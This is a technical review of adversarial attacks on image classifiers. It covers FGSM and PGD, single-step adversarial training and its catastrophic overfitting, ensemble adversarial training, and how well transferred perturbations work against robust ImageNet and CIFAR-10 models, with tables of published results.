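# Transferred attacks on adversarially trained models, and the Jacobian norm as a proxy for local robustness

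## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the input-output Jacobian

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers of the last decade are neural networks, and a change to the picture too slight for a person to notice can switch their answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such altered pictures adversarial examples. They also reported that many pictures altered to fool one network fooled others too, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different images.

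The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. This takes a lot of computation, and it may not protect against transferred attacks, because the training attack targets the network being trained while a real attacker may use perturbations made on another network. Penalising the network's derivatives takes less computation and is meant to limit how much a small change in the input can change the scores.

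### Perturbations, budgets and access

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. In most later work, researchers instead fix the largest change allowed, called the perturbation budget ε, and test whether any change within it causes an error. For a clean image x and a perturbation δ, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, x + δ is an adversarial example if the network classifies x correctly but x + δ incorrectly, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every entry of x + δ is between 0 and 1.

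The bars ‖·‖ denote a norm, a measure of size, and two norms matter here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in the picture simultaneously, each by up to 4 levels on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. An ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

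Budgets in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are on different scales. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Changing each value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, whereas the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) takes from a public leaderboard.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters and gradients. Black-box attacks use less information, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides them into attacks that read the target's output scores, attacks that read only its final label, and transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to another, the target.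 *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes the strict version, in which the attacker never queries the target while computing the perturbation. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" and the target the "victim".

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The two attacks that recur in this field both raise the loss, the quantity that training lowers. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. L(θ, x, y) denotes this loss, where θ is the network's parameters, x is the input and y is the label. The loss gradient, ∇ₓL, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

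Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Near x, the loss is roughly L(x) plus the sum, over all values in the picture, of gradient entry times change. An ℓ∞ budget lets each value move independently, so the best attack under this linear approximation moves each one the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss. The sign of each gradient entry gives that direction. The predicted gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum includes every value in the picture, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to one large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights. For a deep network, the gradient at x may be a poor guide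 to the loss at a distance ε, and FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct the direction along the way.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads:

x⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ⁿ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ⁿ⁾, y)) ]

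Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips every value to within ε of the original picture. Attackers often run the attack from several random starting points inside the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's sign, and the projection keeps the result within a ball of radius ε around the original picture.

### Adversarial training

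Mądry and colleagues also wrote down the problem that adversarial training tries to solve:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the perturbation within the budget with the highest loss for this network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the worst perturbed pictures instead of the clean ones. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no perturbation within the budget fools the network on that picture.

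Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate the solution with an attack. For each batch of images, they run the attack against the current parameters, compute the parameter gradient at the perturbed images, and update the parameters. Mądry and colleagues train only on perturbed images, while the earlier recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues gives clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss.

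Single-step adversarial training performs the inner maximisation with FGSM or a similar method that computes only one gradient. In effect, it maximises a linear approximation of the loss. Multi-step adversarial training uses PGD, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. A low loss on FGSM perturbations implies a low loss on all perturbations within the budget only where the linear approximation is accurate across the whole budget, and training adjusts the parameters that determine how accurate it is.

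Researchers accept the cruder approximation because it takes less computation. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass, a single-step update needs two of each, and K-step PGD needs K + 1 of each. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods that aim for multi-step robustness with an amount of computation closer to that of single-step training. One of them, free adversarial training, replays each batch several times and computes both the parameter gradient and the input gradient in the same backward pass, carrying the perturbation over from one replay to the next. Awad and colleagues use it for all their adversarially trained models.

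### Logits, margins and the Jacobian

A network's logits are its raw class scores, written z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p₁ to p_K, where pₖ is the exponential of zₖ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The margin over a rival class is the top logit minus the rival's logit. When the smallest margin reaches zero, two classes tie and the input lies on the decision boundary.

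The input-output Jacobian J collects the derivatives of all the logits with respect to all the input values:

Jₖᵢ = ∂zₖ / ∂xᵢ

The Jacobian J has one row per class and one column per input value. Row k is the gradient of logit k, a picture-sized array that gives the sensitivity of that logit to each pixel. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, J has 10 × 3,072 entries. For ImageNet, a standard large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, J has about 150 million entries when the input is a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

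Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, arrive at this matrix by asking what a small perturbation does to the scores. To first order,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

with an error that shrinks like the square of the perturbation. If the entries of J are small, a small δ hardly moves any logit. One number for their overall size is the Frobenius norm ‖J‖, the root of the sum of all squared entries, and "Jacobian norm" without further qualification means that. Margins obey the same approximation: the gradient of the margin between classes a and b is row a minus row b. Two rows can both be long and still nearly cancel in that difference, in which case neither logit is stable but their order is.

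One can differentiate the probabilities instead of the logits, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) uses separate symbols for the two matrices. Softmax flattens out when one class has nearly all the probability, so a very confident network can have tiny probability derivatives and large logit derivatives at the same input. Below, "Jacobian" means the matrix of logit derivatives.

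### How the loss gradient follows from the Jacobian

FGSM and PGD use the loss gradient, a single picture-sized array, while a Jacobian penalty acts on the whole matrix. The chain rule connects them. Let y now be the one-hot label, a list with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and let t be the correct class. Cross-entropy is

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

Differentiate with respect to one logit zₖ. The logarithm contributes pₖ, and the first term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. So the derivative is pₖ − yₖ, a result that *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives line by line. Each logit depends on the input through its own row of J, and adding up the contributions gives

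∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with weights equal to the errors in the predicted probabilities.

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the network assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss gradient is then −0.3 times the first row of J, plus 0.2 times the second, plus 0.1 times the third. If the network becomes more confident, with probabilities of 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001, but J stays the same, then each coefficient shrinks to a hundredth of its previous size, and so does the loss gradient.

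The weights add up to zero, so the loss gradient can also be written as minus the sum, over the rival classes j, of pⱼ times the gradient of the margin zₜ − zⱼ. Raising the loss therefore means shrinking these margins, with the most weight on the rival classes that already have the highest probability.

The length of p − y is at most √2 · (1 − pₜ), so the ℓ2 length of the loss gradient is at most √2 · (1 − pₜ) · ‖J‖. A small Jacobian norm therefore guarantees a small loss gradient, but the loss gradient can also be small when the Jacobian norm is large, either because the network is confident or because the weighted rows cancel. Training that penalises the loss gradient can thus succeed partly by raising confidence, which does not in itself reduce a penalty on ‖J‖.

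### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to make such figures comparable. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack is still the usual standard test, and RobustBench, the leaderboard behind *VanillaBench*, uses it to rank models.

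A model shows gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), when its local gradients mislead gradient-based attacks although adversarial examples exist nearby. Croce and Hein give a simple way to produce it, which is to multiply all the logits by a large constant. Every decision stays the same, but pₜ comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss gradient to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

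Transfer attacks get past gradient masking because they take their gradients from another model, and they can also be used to test for it. A white-box attacker has all the information a transfer attacker has and more, so it should do at least as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore lists black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones among the warning signs of masked gradients, along with single-step attacks that outperform iterative ones.

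### The two claims

The first claim is that adversarial training fails against transferred perturbations. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) made this claim only about single-step adversarial training and perturbations computed on undefended models. Later authors have often stated it without that restriction, and it matters a good deal whether the broader claim is justified.

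The second claim is that penalising the Jacobian norm is a cheaper route to local robustness. Hoffman and colleagues add a term to the ordinary training loss:

L + (λ/2) · ‖J(x)‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with the penalty needs no attack in its inner loop, so it should take less computation than adversarial training. By the first-order formula, making the scores less sensitive to small input changes should also move each training image further from the decision boundary.

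Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* that most methods based on adversarial training are ineffective against transferred examples. They propose J-SIGR as a remedy, which penalises the Jacobian norm together with selected input gradients. They justify penalising the norm by arguing that it approximates linearised robustness, the distance to the decision boundary if the network were exactly linear around the input.

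The two claims are linked, though not obviously, since one concerns where a perturbation comes from and the other concerns the size of some derivatives. If the scores change little everywhere within ε of an image, it makes no difference where the perturbation came from, and one remedy covers both white-box and transferred attacks. But the penalty acts on derivatives at the training images, so the case for it depends on how far from each image those derivatives remain a fair guide to how the scores change.

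## Why transferred attacks beat single-step adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training, like a Jacobian penalty, assumes that derivatives taken at an image describe how the network behaves at a distance ε from it. Tramèr and colleagues found that the training can undermine this assumption. They began with an Inception v3 ImageNet model that Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had trained on one-step perturbations. The model withstood one-step white-box attacks, but multi-step attacks computed on the model itself still broke it. Tramèr and colleagues showed that it was also vulnerable to attackers who had no access to it. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that it should resist such attackers, because multi-step attacks transferred poorly from one network to another.

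### Two ways to a low training loss

When FGSM stands in for the inner maximisation, training lowers the loss at one particular perturbed image, x_FGSM. A flexible enough network can make that loss small in two ways. In the first,

L(x_FGSM) ≈ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ 0

so FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation in the budget and even that one is harmless. In the second,

L(x_FGSM) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ)

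so harmful perturbations exist and FGSM misses them. Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the same parameters determine both the network's answers and the quality of the attack that supplies its training images. A loss that curves sharply close to the training images is enough to spoil FGSM. The training loss can be equally low in both cases, so the objective gives no reason to prefer the robust solution.

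Adversarial training weakened the one-step perturbations computed on Inception v3, even when they were used against another network. Perturbations computed on the undefended v3 gave an error rate of 39.2% on Inception v4, which was also undefended, while those computed on the adversarially trained v3 gave only 31.1%. If the trained network had simply learned to recognise FGSM perturbations, the ones computed on it should have fooled v4 about as often as before.

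### The ImageNet experiments

Tramèr and colleagues used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class with the lowest score, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256. On clean images, Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% with or without adversarial training. White-box Step-LL raised this to 69.6% for the undefended model but only 26.6% for the adversarially trained one. When they computed the attack on Inception v4 instead, the adversarially trained v3 had a higher error rate of 36.3%. After single-step training, Inception ResNet v2 also had a higher error rate under the attack from Inception v4 (31.0%) than under the white-box attack (21.4%).

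A transferred attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking, and two other measurements support this explanation. On average, Step-LL reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on an undefended Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02 with adversarial training.

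Gradients can mislead an attack when the loss around the image is nearly flat or strongly curved. Flatness cannot be the explanation here, because a flat loss would have small gradients, and the average gradient norm was larger for the adversarially trained model, at 0.17 against 0.10.

If the trouble is curvature very close to the image, an attacker should be able to escape it by taking a small step in any direction before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step, with a random sign for each pixel value, and the other half for an ordinary Step-LL step from there. This attack also computes only one gradient, and it raised the adversarially trained v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better on this network than one that followed the gradient. On Inception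 ResNet v2, two gradient steps worked better, as usual (41.6%, against 37.5% with the random step), so its gradients were less badly corrupted.

Single-step adversarial training did give some protection against transferred attacks. The worst transferred attack in a larger set of 20 gave the adversarially trained v3 an error rate of 40.8%, while the undefended v3 had 51.2%. That is much less protection than one would expect from the trained model's 26.6% error rate under the white-box attack used in its training. The transferred attacks were stronger than that white-box attack, but far weaker than a randomised white-box attack, which gave an error rate of 64.8%.

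The set of 20 may also have been too weak a test, because all its perturbations came from undefended networks. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, varied both the surrogate and the attack on CIFAR-10. They attacked a 20-layer network with single-step training, using a budget of 16 levels out of 255. One-step perturbations from an undefended surrogate reduced the target's accuracy to 66.7%, compared with 82.7% when the surrogate had also undergone single-step training. With iterative perturbations, the defended surrogate produced the stronger attack, and accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 55.8% for the undefended surrogate. So an attacker who guesses how the target was trained, and trains a surrogate the same way, can do much better than one who uses an undefended one.

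Tramèr and colleagues repeated their tests on the MNIST handwritten digits, where one comparison comes close to isolating the cause. One of their architectures randomly blanks out some input pixels during training. After single-step training, its error was 11.6% under white-box FGSM and at most 8.9% under transferred FGSM, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. When they trained the same architecture without the blanking, white-box error fell to 4.3%, transferred error rose to as much as 17.9%, and error under FGSM after a random step reached 40.6%. Blanking varies the perturbations used in training, which presumably makes the degenerate solution harder to reach, but it helped other architectures only marginally.

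### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed Ensemble Adversarial Training as a remedy. Half of the images in each batch carry one-step perturbations, whose source alternates at random between the network in training and a few fixed networks trained beforehand. Because the fixed networks do not change, the new network cannot learn to make their perturbations weaker. The transferred attacks used for testing came from other networks that had played no part in training.

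| Model | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
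| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Using three fixed networks instead of two made little difference to transferred attacks, so the benefit seems to come mostly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and only a little from greater variety. The method also reduced gradient masking. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models, Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the loss of an iterative attack, up from 7%.

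Ensemble training did not protect the networks against a capable white-box attacker. Iterative attacks and the randomised one-step attack did about as well against them as against the earlier model. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this because they were defending against attackers without access to the model. They also proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, but it is useful only if those attacks are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

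### The NIPS 2017 competition and stronger transfer attacks

The method was soon tested in a public contest that Google Brain organised in 2017 for NIPS, a large machine learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and each defence had to classify images that the other teams' attacks had altered. In the first development round, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions with an average accuracy of 95.3%, ahead of 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were an easy selection, and the model scored 97.9% on them without any attack.

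Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, and most of the top final defences built on it. The winner, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), put a learned noise filter in front of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged their logits. It also scored 95.3% on average, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some attacks. A defence that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released model kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. Attackers could use the released model too. The winning attack, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), computed its perturbations on eight networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained ones, so it was partly a white-box attack on the defences built from them.

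Two years later, Dong, Pang and colleagues (*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, 2019) broke the same three networks using only undefended surrogates. They had noticed that defended networks rely on different regions of an image from ordinary ones, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network's gradient misses those regions. Their attack looks for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, but for small shifts the gradients are nearly the same apart from the shift, so they computed a single gradient and applied a 15 × 15 Gaussian blur before taking the sign.

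The blur was the last of several improvements to the attack. The budget was 16 levels out of 255, almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues used. Plain FGSM, computed jointly on four undefended networks, fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 13.4% of images. Ten smaller steps with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, fooled it on 32.8%. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, an idea from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), raised this to 45.9%, and adding the blur raised it to 78.0%. The full attack fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on 84.8% and 82.7% of images.

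Tramèr and colleagues found that iterative attacks transferred less well than FGSM and that attacking several surrogates together brought no gain. Neither finding held for iterative attacks with momentum, one of which had already won the 2017 competition. In tests by Dong and colleagues, such attacks transferred better than FGSM and improved considerably when they used several surrogates. The condition in Tramèr and colleagues' bound also failed, because the full 2019 attack was far stronger than the one-step perturbations used in training. This happened even though two of the four surrogates had the same architectures as models that had supplied training perturbations for ensemble-trained networks. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) still uses the three networks as standard targets, but it uses surrogates with entirely different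 architectures to make the attacker's task harder.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues examined networks after training had finished. Later researchers tracked single-step training as it ran and found that the failure is sudden. Within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to about zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

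Wong and colleagues also thought they could fix FGSM training simply by starting each perturbation from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% but took more than five times as long. These results seem to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who had also trained with a random step, on MNIST, and got only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues traced the difference to details of the random step. The older method moved every pixel value up or down by the same fixed amount, then took a shorter gradient step. Over ten MNIST runs, it gave 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, while theirs gave 86.21% with a standard deviation under one point.

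In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is better over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did as well as the random start (45.35% against 45.60%, when they stopped both before any collapse). They also tested and rejected the earlier suggestion that the random start works by giving the network more varied perturbations. They ran ten-step PGD training but pushed every perturbation to a corner of the budget, where each pixel value changes by exactly plus or minus ε, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the unrestricted version, so variety made no difference. The random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero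 again.

In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, the collapse came around epoch 23, when PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The run shows a network entering the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

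The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. This is direct evidence that the filter caused the collapse in this small network, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep ones.

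### GradAlign and later work

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to FGSM training:

Ω = E [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, training and testing at the same budget and averaging results over five runs.

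| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Free adversarial training | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a penalty on the loss gradient's norm | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

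GradAlign made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that aligning logits instead of gradients halves the training time and works better. It also reports that one can then drop the alignment and keep only the added noise. Others have adapted the step size to each image or reused perturbations from earlier in training, and *SORA* (2026) reviews these attempts.

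*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and evaluated networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that the two solutions cannot be distinguished by their training loss, and Pan's measurement shows that the loss also changes little between them.

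To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Combined with penalties that keep the logits for clean and perturbed images close together, it prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that the network learns to respond to. Either could be true alongside the curvature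 explanation. The loss of shared features could instead be a result of the collapse, since a network whose training attack no longer works is in effect training on clean images.

### How far the result extends

The evidence that curvature causes the failure is good, because it includes interventions as well as correlations. A random step before the attack, a deleted filter and a penalty on misaligned gradients each change the supposed cause and have the predicted effect. The connection to transfer is less direct, because Wong, Andriushchenko, Pan and their co-authors measure robustness mainly with white-box PGD. It is reasonable to expect a collapsed network to be vulnerable to transferred perturbations too, but the transfer measurements come from Tramèr and colleagues and from Na and colleagues.

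Whether FGSM training collapses also depends on the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255, and the network trained at 4/255 kept 30.6% accuracy under PGD. At 6/255, training collapsed with a random start but not without one. This is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10, but there were too few runs to draw a firm conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues had trained their models with larger budgets, up to 16/256.

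Multi-step training differs because an attack that recomputes its gradient can follow a curved loss. Ten-step PGD training did not collapse at either budget in the table. At 16/255, two-step training collapsed in some runs, and so did free adversarial training, which Awad and colleagues use. Collapse seems to depend on whether the training attack comes close to the worst perturbation in its budget, and single-step attacks most often fail to. The experiments of Tramèr and colleagues therefore give no reason to expect transferred attacks to beat well-trained multi-step models, and testing that would require separate measurements.

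Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign without FGSM training did not make a network noticeably more robust. A nearly linear loss is not enough by itself, because it can still be steep. They also found that penalising the norm of the loss gradient alongside FGSM prevented collapse at 8/255, but at 16/255 the results varied too much between runs to be dependable (13.6%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points). Penalising the gradient's size at the training images leaves its direction free to change within the budget, and a larger budget leaves more room for that change.

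## Transfer measured across collections of adversarially trained models

The first results on transfer to multi-step models were reassuring. Mądry and colleagues reported that their PGD-trained MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 95% under transferred attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% and 64%, respectively. White-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones on both datasets, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had found the reverse for single-step training. Using larger networks and training against stronger attacks also improved resistance to transferred attacks.

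Those figures describe two networks, but researchers can now download or train dozens of robust models and test how attacks transfer among them. Results vary widely between studies, mostly because the studies use different perturbation budgets and count errors differently. In one study, attacks transferred between adversarially trained models eliminate nearly all of the target's accuracy, while in another they succeed about 6% of the time.

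### Attacks at eight times the training budget

Awad and colleagues trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially and took an ordinary version of each from a public library. The resulting 72 models were too many to test every pair, so they used 8 small surrogates to attack 16 larger targets. The surrogates came from four architectures and the targets from eight, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Most were convolutional networks, and the rest were vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches.

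The attack was momentum integrated gradients. At each step it averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, weights the result by the pixel values, and adds momentum. It was run on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of the target models.

| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
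|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Perturbed on ordinary surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Perturbed on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

On average, the adversarially trained targets kept three quarters of their clean accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but only a fifth against attacks from adversarially trained ones. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 57% across the 32 pairs with an ordinary surrogate and a robust target, and from 5% to 28% when both models were robust. Transfer between robust models also depended on architecture. Robust convolutional targets averaged 9% accuracy against robust convolutional surrogates and 24% against the robust transformer surrogate.

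Robust surrogates had a smaller advantage against ordinary targets, and in some cases ordinary surrogates did better. An ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, while the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it only to 11.95%. Ordinary surrogates also did better between two sizes of EfficientNet and between two sizes of vision transformer. An attacker who knows the target's architecture family and knows that the target has no defence does better with an ordinary surrogate.

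Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training creates a risk for everyone who uses it, because each robust model is a good tool for attacking the others. But they trained their models with a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with a budget of 16/255, far beyond what the training prepared them for. Under white-box PGD, the eight robust targets kept an average of 36% accuracy at 2/255 and only 10% at 5/255. The transferred attack at 16/255 did slightly less damage than white-box PGD at 5/255, despite having more than three times the budget.

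The 36% also suggests that training did not collapse, although Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, which can collapse at large budgets. Their models resist multi-step attacks moderately well at their training budget. The 13.16% measures how such models behave far outside that budget, where white-box attacks already succeed.

### The same question at 4/255

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, set out to measure transfer without this problem. Their main test used a budget of 4/255, one surrogate at a time, and no queries to the target. It included only the 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, so errors on clean images were not counted as successful attacks. They used plain ten-step PGD, which has no features designed to help transfer.

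The first comparison used two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network fooled the robust one on 2 of 500 images (0.4%), and six attacks designed to transfer reached at most 2.2%. In the opposite direction, PGD perturbations computed on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6% of images. A shared architecture therefore helps an attacker little when only one of the two models is robust.

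They then attacked each of four robust models, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B), with adversarial examples made on the others. The diagonal of the table shows the white-box rates, where each model is its own surrogate.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 fooled | ConvNeXt-B fooled | ViT-B fooled | Swin-B fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
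| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The twelve transferred attacks average 5.8%, and each does much worse than the white-box attack on the same target. OPS, the best purpose-built transfer attack in the tests on ordinary models, averaged 5.9% here, so its sophistication made almost no difference.

A low transfer rate can mean that two models have different weaknesses, or merely that the target has few weaknesses of any kind. To separate these, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide by the target's white-box rate:

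normalised transfer rate = (transferred success rate on the target) / (white-box success rate on the target)

For ConvNeXt-B attacked from Swin-B, this is 2.2 / 14.2, or 15%. Across the twelve robust pairs, the normalised rate ranges from 10% to 32% and averages 18%. It is about 1% when the ordinary ResNet-50 is used to attack its robust twin. Robust models evidently share much more with one another than with an ordinary model, even across architectures. But a white-box attacker still succeeds about five times as often as a transfer attacker with a robust surrogate.

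The images counted in the numerator may not be among those in the denominator, so a ratio of 15% does not mean that 15% of the white-box successes transferred. The ratio is also noisy when both counts are small. For example, attacks transferred from ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B on seven images, and the white-box attack succeeded on 71.

### Do large budgets overstate transfer?

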